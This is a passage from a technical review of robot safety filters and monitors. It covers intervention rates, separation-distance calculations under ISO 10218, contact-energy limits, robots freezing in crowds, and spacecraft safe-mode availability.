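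The completion rates make the small corrections look better than they are, because a run counts as completed even if the object came too close to the terminals on the way. Subtracting the hazardous runs from the completed ones shows that at least 41.1 per cent of runs were both successful and safe with retreating, and at least 32.8 per cent with barrier projection.

This result does not clearly refute the case for minimal intervention. The proofs about the largest safe set assume that a robot on the edge of the set can stay safe from there, and Cao and colleagues' filter does not guarantee this. It looks only three steps ahead and assumes that the object will not turn during that time. Under the joint rule, its margin was also exactly the distance at which a run counted as hazardous, so an object at the edge of the permitted region had no room for error.

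A wider margin might therefore have made the small corrections safer, but Cao and colleagues compared the fallback actions at fixed margins and varied the margins only for retreating. Another of their tests suggests that it would. They placed the battery module at random and used the combined rule with a margin of 30 mm for the pair. Sampled search then completed 74.5 per cent of tasks, with 2.6 per cent of runs hazardous, and retreating completed 70.3 per cent, with 0.5 per cent hazardous. Without a filter, the robot completed 75.5 per cent of tasks, and 11.5 per cent of runs were hazardous. Here an owner would have a real choice between slightly more work and slightly less risk. Holding was again a poor option and completed 54.2 per cent of tasks.

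Only some of the results held when Cao and colleagues switched to a second trained controller, whose task was to carry a bowl. With the keep-out rule, retreating reduced hazardous runs from 9.4 to 6.2 per cent, while holding and both kinds of small correction left them at 9.4 per cent. But holding and retreating completed the same share of tasks, 56.2 per cent, so the large penalty for holding may depend on how a particular controller reacts when its arm stops moving.

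All these figures are for a filter that knows the exact positions and shapes of the objects. Cao and colleagues also tested it with wrong distances. An error of typically 20 mm in the position of each terminal raised hazardous runs under the keep-out rule from 1.6 to 9.4 per cent and reduced completed tasks from 44.3 to 37.5 per cent. An error of only 10 mm in the size of the carried object made 12.0 per cent of runs hazardous. The size error did more harm because a robot that underestimates the object it is carrying underestimates every danger at once, while errors in two terminal positions can partly cancel out.

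### Counting the states in which a filter intervenes

The share of steps with an intervention depends on where the main controller takes the robot. In *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, Park, Sung and Ahn (2026) also measured restrictiveness independently of the robot's route. They simulated a robot at full speed, facing a fixed direction among obstacles, placed it at every point of a fine grid, and counted the points where the filter would intervene.

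Their filter simulates the robot's next command followed by each of many random sequences of further commands. If at least one sequence avoids every obstacle and ends at a standstill, the filter lets the command through and stores that sequence as a backup. Otherwise, the robot follows the backup stored earlier. Such a filter is safe if its model of the robot is right and it simulates far enough ahead for the robot to stop. It may still intervene needlessly, because there may be a safe sequence it did not test.

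The number of sequences limits how likely this is. If the filter tries

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

sequences and none is safe, then with confidence 1 − β the chance that another random sequence would have been safe is at most ε. For ε = 0.1 and a β of one in ten thousand trillion, N is 757. Cutting ε to 0.01 requires 7,569 sequences.

Park and colleagues compared two ways of generating the sequences. One draws them around a single best guess. The other keeps several separate groups of guesses, so it can explore routes on both sides of an obstacle.

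| Sequences tried | Interventions, several groups | Interventions, single guess |
|---|---|---|
| 379 | 4,717 | 5,794 |
| 757 | 4,672 | 5,730 |
| 7,569 | 4,549 | 5,601 |

Trying 20 times as many sequences reduced the count by less than 4 per cent, compared with almost 19 per cent for exploring several routes. In a test drive, the filter with the single guess stopped the robot permanently, while the one that explored several routes led it to its goal.

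The formula gives the same guarantee for both methods, even though one of them intervenes at about a thousand more points. The guarantee limits how often the filter overlooks a safe sequence among those it tends to generate, but does not cover those it rarely generates. Park and colleagues acknowledge that it is not an absolute measure of restrictiveness. The grid count can rank two filters directly, but it weights every point equally, whether the robot crosses it every minute or never visits it.

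A test at a simulated road junction without traffic lights gives a better idea of how often the filter intervenes unnecessarily in practice. A learned controller steered three, four or five vehicles through 100 test cases each and caused collisions in 4, 12 and 15 of them, respectively. With the filter there were no collisions, but it intervened in 8, 21 and 38 cases, of which 4, 9 and 23 would have ended without a collision anyway. With five vehicles, the filter slowed or stopped traffic unnecessarily in more cases than those in which it prevented a collision.

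### Handing control back

After a takeover, Park and colleagues' filter returns control to the main controller automatically. It checks a new command at every step and lets it through as soon as it finds a safe continuation. In the classical Simplex design, which pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler, trusted backup, the backup may keep control permanently. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2020) added a separate condition for returning control to a neural network, which is retrained after a takeover to make another takeover less likely.

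The monitor can safely hand control back to the main controller as long as it keeps checking the takeover condition, but the robot may still get no work done. Suppose the main controller keeps driving at 0.5 m/s towards an obstacle, and the monitor takes over 0.5 m away and backs the robot up at the same speed. If the monitor returns control at 0.51 m, the robot moves back and forth 25 times a second, ignoring the time it needs to change direction. If the monitor waits until 1 m, each cycle takes 2 seconds, which strains the motors less, but the robot still makes no progress. Universal permissiveness, AG(EF s), does not rule this out, because the main controller could choose another route at any time.

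*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) tests a filter for a mobile robot that accepts spoken-style instructions such as "move slowly around the bed". In simulated homes and gardens, a run failed if the robot had not reached its goal after 35 seconds. The study separately counted runs in which the filter kept overriding the main controller although a usable path existed. This happened in 7 of 110 runs overall, and in up to 20 per cent of runs for some types of instruction. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists deadlock among the open problems of filters that enforce a barrier condition, along with cases where no command satisfies the condition.

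Feng and colleagues also compared two filters for overriding a robot's commands. One leaves the command alone until the predicted safety distance falls below a threshold, then switches to the safest command it can find. The other picks, from 25 standard commands, the one closest to the original that does not reduce the safety distance too fast. The second filter gave smoother speed changes, which helped with instructions to slow down, but it made little difference when the robot only had to keep out of an area. It took 10 milliseconds per decision instead of 2, which is still fast enough for a controller that issues 20 commands a second.

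### Weighing risk against productivity

A filter that treats safety as an absolute limit cannot accept a tiny risk for a large gain in output. Some controllers for cobots, the robots that work next to people in factories, make this trade explicitly. Gleirscher and Calinescu's method selects among candidate controllers by criteria such as risk and productivity, and it penalizes time spent recovering from a hazard.

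A hypothetical robot cell shows what such a model calculates. A worker reaches into the cell 20 times per shift. If the cobot stops each time and waits for a manual restart, it loses 2 minutes per entry, or 40 minutes per shift. If it slows down and resumes by itself, it loses 15 seconds per entry, or 5 minutes per shift. If the chance of an injury per entry is one in ten million with the stop and one in a million with the slowdown, the expected number of injuries over 250 shifts is 0.0005 with the stop and 0.005 with the slowdown. If the limit for that period is 0.001 expected injuries, the designer has to choose the stop. If the limit is 0.01, the designer can choose the slowdown, which saves 35 minutes per shift compared with the stop.

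The computer can find the most productive controller within the limit, but people have to set the limit and supply the probabilities. The times of work cycles near people are easy to measure, but a factory would need millions of entries to check a one-in-a-million probability of injury. A tenfold error in that probability would change the choice of controller in this example.

### Controllers that learn with a filter in place

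In the tests so far, the filter was added after the main controller was finished. A filter can also be used during reinforcement learning, in which a controller tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The filter blocks dangerous actions, and the controller adapts to it, which can make the controller better or worse.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared three kinds of filter on two simulated tasks: keeping a pendulum upright and stabilising a drone that can move only in a vertical plane. Action replacement swaps an unsafe action for a random safe one or for a backup controller's action. Action projection replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one, as barrier projection does. Action masking lets the controller choose only from safe actions. The researchers used five learning algorithms and repeated each training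 run with ten random starting points.

Every controller with a filter stayed safe throughout training, while those without one kept breaking the limits even after their performance levelled off. On the drone task, where the methods differed most clearly, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward and relied on the filter less than the other methods did.

Here too, the smallest correction was not the best one, for reasons similar to those Cao and colleagues give. Projection puts the drone on the border of the safe region, where few safe actions are left for the next step. After several unsafe proposals in a row, there may be almost none. Krasowski and colleagues also found projection harder to run, because small numerical errors sometimes kept the computer from finding a solution. They therefore advise against it unless the designer already has a suitable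 formula for it. However, both tasks reward the controller for staying near a resting position, so a random safe action does little harm. It might do more harm when a robot is carrying a glass through a doorway.

Deducting some reward whenever the filter intervened improved the results further. With this penalty, controllers under replacement and projection needed the fewest interventions and earned more reward than the average controller trained without a filter. For these tasks, then, guaranteeing safety did not reduce performance once training was over. Krasowski and colleagues warn that the penalty could fail on other tasks, and that an overly cautious filter might only allow a car to stand at the roadside.

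A controller may also come to depend on its filter. If the filter silently corrects a bad command, the controller earns the reward for the corrected one and has no reason to stop issuing the bad one. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) examines this with 880 controllers, trained with four kinds of filter or none, and with several ways of informing the controller about corrections. It tests every controller with the filter on and with it off, and concludes that training with a filter always carries a risk of dependence. The filters that helped learning most switch to a fixed backup controller at the edge of a safe region computed in advance.

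When a controller depends on the safety filter, the guarantee still holds as long as the filter works, but the robot loses a layer of protection. A controller that has learned to avoid danger by itself offers some safety even if the filter fails, and it triggers fewer interventions. An owner can check for dependence by running the controller without the filter in simulation, where crashes do no damage.

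Hamilton and colleagues also give a reason to distrust comparisons that favour safe methods. They tried to reproduce published results and found that researchers had often given the safe methods easier starting conditions or more careful tuning. When Hamilton and colleagues evened out these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) treats reliance on the filter as an advantage. Its controllers decide what to do and how long to wait before the next update, so that they need less communication. With a filter and a penalty for triggering it, the average time between updates was 0.385 s for a pendulum, 0.308 s for a pole balanced on a cart and 0.281 s for a drone. Without them, it fell to 0.266, 0.167 and 0.222 s, and the cart and the drone strayed further from their targets. The filter presumably made the robots more capable by letting the controllers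 wait longer safely, but the test removed the filter and the penalty together, so it does not separate their effects. In a variant in which the controller could not choose its waiting time, the filter took over on 80.6 per cent of the pendulum's steps, which kept the pendulum safe but left the learned controller contributing little.

### A better controller with a less effective monitor

Manufacturers keep updating learned controllers after testing the safety monitor. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli used simulated driving to study how these updates affect the monitor. They found that a better controller can make its monitor less effective.

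Suppose a controller makes 100 dangerous errors a year and the monitor catches 90 of them, which leaves 10 accidents. Further training reduces the errors to 30. If the training mainly removed obvious errors, such as driving straight at a visible obstacle, the monitor will miss a larger share of those that remain. It might now catch 20 of the 30, or 67 per cent instead of 90. There are still 10 accidents, although the controller makes 70 per cent fewer errors. If the training also introduced two new errors that the monitor misses, there are 12 accidents, and the robot is more dangerous than it was before the training.

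This effect does not occur with a monitor that enforces an invariant for every possible command, as long as the assumptions of the monitor's model hold. It can occur with monitors that catch only some errors, and in cases that a proof leaves out, such as an obstacle the sensors miss. A manufacturer has to test the controller and monitor together again after each update, because it cannot predict accidents by multiplying the controller's new error rate by the monitor's old miss rate.

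### Hazards and costs outside the test

A benchmark can count only the hazards that its designers thought of. One that scored only collisions, for example, would have missed the short circuits. Cao and colleagues also tested a monitor that reacts to contact, a common way to detect trouble with robot arms. It intervened on 9.7 per cent of actions but did not reduce the number of hazardous runs, because two thirds of the dangerous approaches involved no contact.

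A benchmark's layout matters as much as its scoring. With the terminals at bench height, the arm carried its object over them and never came within 20 mm of both, even without a filter. Testing only that layout would have suggested that the filter was unnecessary. The danger appeared when Cao and colleagues raised the terminals into the arm's path. A factory could accidentally make the same change by rearranging its benches.

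Most of these tests also used simulations with perfect sensors. Shen and colleagues' arm and Molnar and colleagues' drone and four-legged robot are exceptions, but those experiments checked whether the robots stayed out of forbidden regions, not how much work they got done.

The simulations also leave out the work of rescuing the robot. After a failed run, the computer resets the scene, but in a recycling plant someone would have to free an arm that had frozen over a charged battery. In the main battery test, the robot failed 57 of 100 tasks when it retreated and 85 when it held still. If a worker needed 5 minutes to sort out each failure, holding still would take up about 140 more minutes of the worker's time than retreating. The difference would be larger if the worker first had to make the battery safe to approach, and smaller if most failures only left the object in the wrong place.

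## Trials of robots working and moving among people

Real people walk past a robot, lean over its work or stop beside it to talk, whereas obstacles in a simulation move as the programmer decided. How often people do these things largely determines how much working time the robot loses to its safety monitor. Researchers have measured this loss in factory cells, where a robot arm shares its workspace with a worker, and in crowds, where a mobile robot must find a way between pedestrians.

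### How far a robot has to keep from a worker

Many cells shared by robots and workers rely on speed and separation monitoring. Sensors measure the distance between the worker and the robot, and the monitor slows or stops the robot so that it is at rest before the worker can reach it. In *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, Marvel and Norcross (2016) assign this function to external observer systems in the cell, which act as a safety monitor separate from the main controller.

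Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the terms of the calculation:

required distance = person's travel + robot's travel while reacting + robot's travel while braking + C + Z

The person's travel is counted until the robot is at rest. C, the intrusion distance, is how far a hand or arm can get into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. Without C and Z, this is the condition for passive safety, the guarantee that a robot is at rest before any collision.

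Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give values for a UR10e, a common industrial arm. The person walks at 1.6 m/s, the robot reacts within 0.15 s and brakes at 2.5 m/s², and the allowances come to 0.25 m. If the arm is moving towards the person at 1 m/s, it needs 0.4 s to brake, and the required distance is

1.6 × (0.15 + 0.4) + 1 × 0.15 + 1²/(2 × 2.5) + 0.25 = 0.88 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.25 = 1.48 m

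The person's travel is the largest term, and it stays the largest at other speeds.

| Robot's speed | Person's travel | Robot's travel | Allowances | Required distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.56 m | 0.13 m | 0.25 m | 0.94 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.88 m | 0.35 m | 0.25 m | 1.48 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.52 m | 1.10 m | 0.25 m | 2.87 m |

Better brakes therefore help mainly by giving the person less time to walk before the robot stops. Brakes twice as strong would shorten the distance at 1 m/s from 1.48 to 1.06 m, and three quarters of that reduction comes from the person walking less far.

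The calculation assumes that the person is always walking straight at the robot, so the arm is limited to 0.56 m/s even when someone is standing 1 m away with their back to it. If the monitor could establish that this person would stay there, the same formula would allow 1.6 m/s.

The assumption is even more wasteful when the approaching object is a driverless transport vehicle. In an example by Himmelsbach and colleagues, a robot moving at 2.5 m/s needs 2.92 m of space before any allowances, and about 1.6 m of that accounts for the distance the person travels. They propose dropping this term when a thermal camera on the arm detects nothing as warm as a person. In their measurements, a narrow-angle camera detected a person up to 4 m away, but a wide-angle one could not distinguish a person from an empty room beyond about 2 m. A monitor using the wide-angle camera might therefore mistake a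 distant worker for a vehicle and leave out the largest term. The extra lidar on the airport robot posed the same kind of risk.

### What ISO 10218 requires since 2025

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for manufacturers, and Part 2 is for the companies that build robots into working cells. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2011 edition did not address robots that work alongside people. In 2016, a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066, set limits on force, pressure and speed for this kind of work. The new Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), incorporates most of that specification.

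Part 2 puts the calculation of the separation distance in a normative annex, so a company that relies on speed and separation monitoring has to follow it. The limits for contact between robot and person are in an informative annex, which gives guidance, although Part 2 also has a section on verifying such limits in the finished cell. Part 1 now sets lower requirements for the safety controls of very weak robots than for those of other robots, as the consultancy IBF Solutions explains.

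The new edition no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". ISO reasons that only an application can be collaborative, since the danger depends on the tool, the workpiece and the layout as well as the arm. For example, an arm that is allowed to touch people while carrying a sponge is not allowed to while carrying a blade. The cost of the restrictions therefore has to be worked out separately for each robot cell.

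The standard covers workplaces with restricted or no public access, where the people near the robot are working adults. Hartmann and colleagues add that Part 1 excludes service robots that deal with the public and applications with mobile platforms. A patrol robot in a shopping centre is therefore outside its scope.

### Stopping before contact or allowing a light touch

A monitor can also let the robot touch people, provided the contact is too weak to injure them. The standard's term for this is power and force limiting. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes such a monitor, developed at the Technical University of Munich. It extends an earlier design, from *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022), that always stopped the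 robot before anyone could touch it.

Like Park and colleagues' filter, the monitor allows a movement only if the robot can stop safely after it. Otherwise, it makes the robot carry out the last stop that passed the check. To check a movement, the monitor calculates everywhere that each part of the robot and of the person's body could be until the robot is at rest. The movement passes if the robot and the person cannot collide, or can collide only with an energy below the injury limit.

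The energy limit depends on whether the robot could trap the person against a table or between its own links. For contact between a hand and a sharp-edged tool, Thumm and colleagues use 0.02 joules if the hand could be trapped and 0.375 joules if it is free to move away. In one test, their arm had an effective mass of 4.26 kg at the point of contact. Using the formula for kinetic energy, ½mv², the two limits correspond to speeds of about 0.10 and 0.42 m/s for that mass, so the arm can move about four times as fast if a monitor can rule out trapping.

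The standard also allows a simpler option, in which the robot never moves faster than 0.25 m/s. With the same effective mass, the arm would have 0.13 joules of kinetic energy at that speed, more than six times the limit for a trapped hand and a sharp edge, so Thumm and colleagues do not count this option as provably safe.

To compare the options, the researchers recorded the movements of six people who each did five tasks beside a stationary robot, such as stacking blocks, driving in screws and assembling a module. Each task lasted three minutes. They then simulated how much of its planned movement the robot would have completed in that time with different monitors, compared with no monitor. The table gives the averages for a blunt tool.

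| Rule | Movement completed | Provably safe |
|---|---|---|
| Stop while anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop at the last moment before contact is possible | 59.2% | Yes |
| Keep to 0.25 m/s while anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% | No |
| Limit contact energy as if every contact could trap the person | 82.3% | Yes |
| Limit contact energy according to whether trapping is possible | 92.6% | Yes |

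The fixed stop zone did so badly because the participants worked inside the robot's workspace the whole time. If a worker were inside it for only 10 per cent of a shift, and restarts took no time, the robot would complete about 91 per cent of its movement with the fixed zone and 99 per cent with the best monitor. An owner with such a cell might reasonably prefer the fixed zone, which is simpler.

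Recordings of people beside a stationary robot do not show how they react to a moving one, so Thumm and colleagues repeated the comparison on a real arm, a Schunk LWA 4P, with a user working within its reach. The arm completed 93.7 per cent of its movement with the contact-energy monitor and 55.9 per cent with the monitor that stops it before contact. These figures are close to the simulated ones, so the simulation was probably fairly accurate.

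The contact-energy monitor allows more movement, but it also allows a moving robot to hit people gently, whereas a robot that stops before contact is at rest when someone touches it. Safety then depends on the injury limits. The limits for free contact with sharp tools assume that human skin behaves like an animal's dewclaw, and the proof assumes that nobody actively moves into a harmful contact. Thumm and colleagues checked the forces with a certified measuring device that imitates different body parts. They made five measurements for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts, and none of the 100 exceeded its limit. This is good evidence that the arm stays within the limits, but it does not show whether the limits are right.

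### Shorter cycles on real tasks

In a trial at Johannes Kepler University Linz, a KUKA iiwa robot arm tightened three screws on an engine block while a worker did other jobs there. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, used a depth camera and neural networks to locate the worker, and the arm slowed to a contact-safe speed only when the worker came too close. With the best network, the work cycle was more than 15 per cent shorter than with a commercial laser scanner, and up to 35 per cent shorter than with no sensor, when the arm had to keep to the contact-safe speed throughout.

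The best network was slow to produce its results, which lengthens the required distance, but it shortened that distance by locating individual body parts more accurately. Choosing a sensor for speed alone would have been a mistake here.

Bricher and Müller repeated each cycle ten times with one person, and they present the work as a feasibility study. In some poses, one of their recognition methods failed to detect the person at all. A factory using such a monitor would need another safeguard, which might use up some of the 15 per cent.

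Parma and colleagues let a robot arm leave its path to avoid people. In a 15,000-second simulation using recorded human movements, an arm that had to stay on its path under the classical distance rule completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task. With a safety filter that let the arm swerve freely, it completed 994. However, the arm strayed far from its path, and in a real cell it might have hit nearby equipment. Another controller, which limited how far the arm could swerve, reduced the average deviation by 63 per cent in the simulation and by about half on a physical UR10e.

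Part of that gain may come from a less cautious assumption about how people move. The new controllers predict movement from the person's measured speed and acceleration, and the 0.25 m allowance has to cover sudden changes. Under the classical rule, a person can cover 0.88 m while an arm moving at 1 m/s reacts and stops. The controllers update their prediction 500 times a second, so they would soon detect a sudden step towards the arm, but they can't make the arm brake faster.

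A better main controller can reduce the loss without any change to the monitor. *Learning and planning for optimal synergistic human-robot coordination in manufacturing contexts* (2025) reports a trial in which the robot planned its tasks around what the worker was doing. The work took 154.6 seconds on average, compared with 181.2 seconds under a baseline planner. The robot and the worker were less than 0.4 m apart in 0.85 per cent of measurements, compared with 15.95 per cent under the baseline. Participants rated the two planners differently on satisfaction and fluency, but not on perceived safety. People may therefore be poor judges of how often a robot comes close to them.

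### Two cells in working factories

A wide protective field allows a robot to move at high speed, but it may extend into an aisle where passers-by keep triggering stops, so the widest field is not always the most productive. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) treat this as a calculation that weighs the time lost to stops against the time lost to moving slowly.

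With the UR10e values, whether the arm gets more done at the higher or the lower speed depends on how often it has to stop. A field of 1.48 m allows 1 m/s, and one of 1.25 m allows 0.8 m/s. Beside a busy aisle, the wide field might cause 50 stops an hour and the narrow one 5. If each stop takes 20 seconds, the arm then covers 2,600 m an hour with the wide field and 2,800 m with the narrow one. In a quiet corner, where the wide field might cause 5 stops an hour and the narrow one none, the arm covers 3,500 m with the wide field and 2,880 m with the narrow one.

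An engineer setting up a new robot cell doesn't know how many people will walk past. Bajrami and colleagues, most of them at the Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation in Stuttgart, therefore installed cameras in two working production cells and recorded people's paths over several shifts. A program replayed these paths against different protective fields and counted the stops each would have caused. In one cell, the protective distance could shrink from 1.744 to 1.435 m and still satisfy the distance formula. Productivity rose by an average of 9 per cent across the two cells.

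The camera produces recommendations and never controls the robot. A safety engineer reviews each recommendation and puts it through the normal acceptance procedure, so an error in the camera's data can waste time but cannot weaken the guarantee. The participating companies insisted on this before they allowed an installation.

Nine per cent is much less than in some laboratory tests. Bajrami and colleagues cite a controller by Scalera and colleagues that cut total task time by up to 60.8 per cent, compared with a fixed zone, by continuously adjusting its safety zones. But the 9 per cent comes from real production, with workers doing their normal jobs. It is an average over two cells, and confidentiality agreements prevent the publication of the full data, so nobody else can check how much of the improvement came from the smaller field.

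No other companies agreed to take part. The participating companies were reluctant to change a cell that had passed its acceptance test, because any change requires a new risk assessment. Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey of German companies that install robots, in which 75 per cent said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve. Only 32 per cent thought it worthwhile to reassess a running cell using data. Some robots probably run slower than safety requires because a new assessment would cost more than the lost time.

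Time lost by a robot is also an imperfect measure of lost output. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, a 2026 study of a Korean production line, compares a robot with human workers who take a ten-minute break after every 50 minutes. The robot was slower per piece, but its projected output at normal speed overtook the workers' output after about an hour. The study reports a separate cycle time for the robot that includes pauses and slowdowns while workers load or remove material. The worker beside the robot could test finished parts while it soldered, but the robot's cycle time doesn't include that gain.

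Unpredictable slowdowns can make the next station on the line wait. *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) predicts these slowdowns from process data. Better predictions let a factory plan around the delays.

### Ninety minutes without an injury

Short trials measure lost time well because the robot loses some in almost every run. In the simulated comparison by Thumm and colleagues, the robot completed 59.2 per cent of the movement under the monitor that stops it before contact, with a standard deviation of 19.7 points over 30 trials. If the trials were independent, the average would be accurate to within about 7 points. The trials came from only six people, so the real uncertainty is larger, but it would have to be several times larger to account for a gap of 33 points.

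The 30 recordings are too short to show that injuries are rare. They total 90 minutes, so even if the robot had been moving throughout and nobody had been hurt, they would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only injury rates above two per hour. Showing with the same confidence that a robot injures fewer than one person in a million hours would take three million hours without an injury, which is a year of operation for a thousand robots that each run for 3,000 hours a year.

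For rare injuries, the case for these monitors therefore depends on the proof, the measured forces and the assumptions about people. A trial can still show that an assumption is wrong, for example if one participant lunges at the arm faster than the assumed maximum of 1.6 m/s. A trial in which nobody does so is only weak evidence that the maximum is right.

### When a crowd leaves no way through

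A mobile robot in a crowd cannot slow down and wait for people to leave, as a robot in a work cell can. In *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), Trautman and Krause described the freezing robot problem, which can occur when a robot tries to avoid every movement that people might make. As the robot looks further ahead, the area that each person might occupy grows, until these areas cover every possible path. The robot then stops, although people around it are walking through the same space without difficulty.

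Even in a crowd that isn't dense, a robot may be unable to find a path that is certain to stay free. Suppose people stand 4 m apart in rows and columns, giving each 16 m² of floor, and each could walk in any direction at 1.6 m/s. The areas they could reach touch after 1.25 seconds and cover the whole floor after 1.8 seconds, long before a robot that needs ten seconds could cross the hall.

The at-rest guarantee is less demanding, because the robot only has to be able to stop before anyone reaches it, but in a dense enough crowd it too prevents the robot from moving. Suppose a robot has the reaction time and brakes of the factory example, and the robot and each person are 0.5 m wide. When the robot passes between two people whose centres are 2 m apart, it has 0.5 m of clearance on each side and may drive at about 0.3 m/s. If they are 1.4 m apart, the clearance is only 0.2 m. A person can cover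 0.24 m in the 0.15 seconds before the brakes act, so the monitor cannot let the robot move at all, even though it would fit through.

More accurate predictions would help in the sparse hall but may not in the tight crowd. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone is going, because the gaps it needs may not exist yet. Pedestrians create these gaps for one another by slowing down or turning a shoulder. The paper also points out that a crowd can hide the landmarks a robot uses to work out its position. A monitor that keeps a robot out of a prohibited zone, like the one on the airport robot, would then have to widen its margin or stop the robot.

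Trautman and Krause's remedy was to predict the robot's and the pedestrians' movements together, assuming that each makes room for the other. They later tested it with Ma and Murray on a robot in a busy cafeteria, and reported the results in a 2013 paper subtitled "the case for cooperation".

In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) describe a method that predicts where pedestrians will walk, marks the zone in which the robot would freeze or get in people's way, and steers round it. They report that, in simulation and on real robots in difficult indoor settings, the robot froze over 80 per cent less often than with earlier methods and reached its goal up to 50 per cent more often. The method needs free space to steer into, so it probably helps less in a corridor that is full from wall to wall.

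### Relying on people to step aside

People make room for one another, and a robot designed without accounting for this moves more cautiously than necessary. But if its safety monitor relies on people making room, the guarantee changes from "the robot is at rest before any collision, whatever people do" to "there is no collision as long as people react as predicted". The toddler whom the patrol robot hit in 2016 had fallen down and could not have stepped aside. Someone looking at a phone might not notice the robot, and a blind person might not know which way to move. If a robot passes 500 people a day and one in a thousand fails to react, it will encounter such a person every other day on average.

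A designer can keep the stronger guarantee by building the assumption that people will cooperate into the main controller only. The controller steers toward a gap that is predicted to open, and the monitor permits the movement once the gap is there. If the two people standing 1.4 m apart each move 15 cm aside, the robot may pass between them at about 0.13 m/s. If they stay where they are, the robot waits, so safety does not depend on their cooperation.

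This arrangement has a weakness that a factory cell doesn't. Pedestrians usually make room because someone is coming towards them, so they have no reason to move for a robot that the monitor holds still. The robot could ask people to let it through, with a light or a spoken request. Otherwise the monitor would have to let it creep forward slowly enough that contact does no harm, as in power and force limiting. Thumm and colleagues' limit for blunt contact with the chest is 1.6 joules, which a 60 kg robot reaches at 0.23 m/s if all its kinetic energy counts towards the limit. But that limit comes from a standard for adults working beside industrial robots, and it would be a poor guide to how hard a robot may hit a small child.

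## Service records of robots stopped by their own safety systems

How much working time a monitor costs in service depends on how often it stops the robot and on how long the robot then takes to get back to work. Availability, the robot's share of working time, combines the two:

availability = mean time between interventions / (mean time between interventions + mean recovery time)

The time between interventions includes only the hours in which the robot can work. If a monitor stops a robot once every 50 hours and someone nearby restarts it in 10 minutes, the robot's availability is 50/50.17, or 99.7 per cent. With the same monitor and safety proof, availability falls to 50/98, or 51 per cent, if recovery takes 48 hours because a technician has to travel to the robot.

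Halving the recovery time raises availability as much as halving the number of stops. For the robot with the 48-hour recovery, either change raises it to 68 per cent. Shortening recovery is often easier to do safely because it doesn't require changing the monitor's rules, whereas reducing the number of stops may require narrower margins or better sensors.

An irreversible intervention therefore loses the owner working time as well as putting some states out of the robot's reach. AG(EF move) does not measure that time, since it is false whether outside help arrives in ten minutes or never. After a prohibited-zone stop, Masson's airport robot loses little time if the operator is at the end of the runway, but a whole night's work if nobody comes before morning.

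### Spacecraft that wait for instructions

Some of the best records of such stops come from spacecraft. When a spacecraft's software detects a fault it cannot resolve, it puts the craft into safe mode. The software then switches off everything inessential, usually including the scientific instruments, keeps the craft powered and able to receive radio commands, and waits for engineers on Earth to respond.

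Safe mode protects the craft rather than bystanders, and the mechanism that triggers it is not always independent of the main computer. On the Mars rover Perseverance, the main computer checks for regular pings from the radio. According to Discover Magazine's *Science on Mars Paused as NASA Investigates Mysterious Issue*, the computer missed 25 pings in a row over about 100 seconds on 30 October 2026, then switched to the backup radio and put the rover into safe mode. A strict definition would not count this check as a safety monitor, but the rover lost working time in the same way.

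In 2018, Travis Imken and colleagues published an analysis of 240 safe modes on 21 interplanetary spacecraft, starting with Galileo, which NASA launched in 1989. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019), in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, fitted statistical curves to these data. The curves give a mean of 245 days between safe modes and a mean recovery time of about 56 hours, or 2.3 days. By the formula above, availability is

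245 / (245 + 2.3) = 99.1 per cent

so an average craft loses about three and a half days a year.

Few spacecraft enter safe mode at the average rate. In the fitted curve, half of the intervals between safe modes are shorter than about 150 days, and the risk of another safe mode is highest soon after the last one. This higher early risk may only reflect that the data combine trouble-prone spacecraft with reliable ones. About a quarter of recoveries take more than 72 hours, and the better-fitting of the two recovery curves puts 5 per cent in a separate group that takes around nine days.

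One stop can also cause the next. NASA's *TESS Status Updates* (2026) describes two stops of TESS, a space telescope that searches for planets around other stars. The telescope went into safe mode on 8 April 2024 and was observing again by 17 April. It went back into safe mode on 23 April because its propulsion system had not regained pressure after the first stop, and it resumed observing on 3 May. Pujari and colleagues assume that one stop never causes another, so their model would treat the second stop as a coincidence.

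### When a recovery counts as complete

A spacecraft may stay out of service after it leaves safe mode. MAVEN, a Mars orbiter, went into safe mode on 16 February 2023 and left it the next day, but NASA did not expect normal science to resume until 23 February. Engineers also got the Perseverance rover out of safe mode, but then found that its backup radio was transmitting at only about half the expected power. The rover stayed idle while they investigated.

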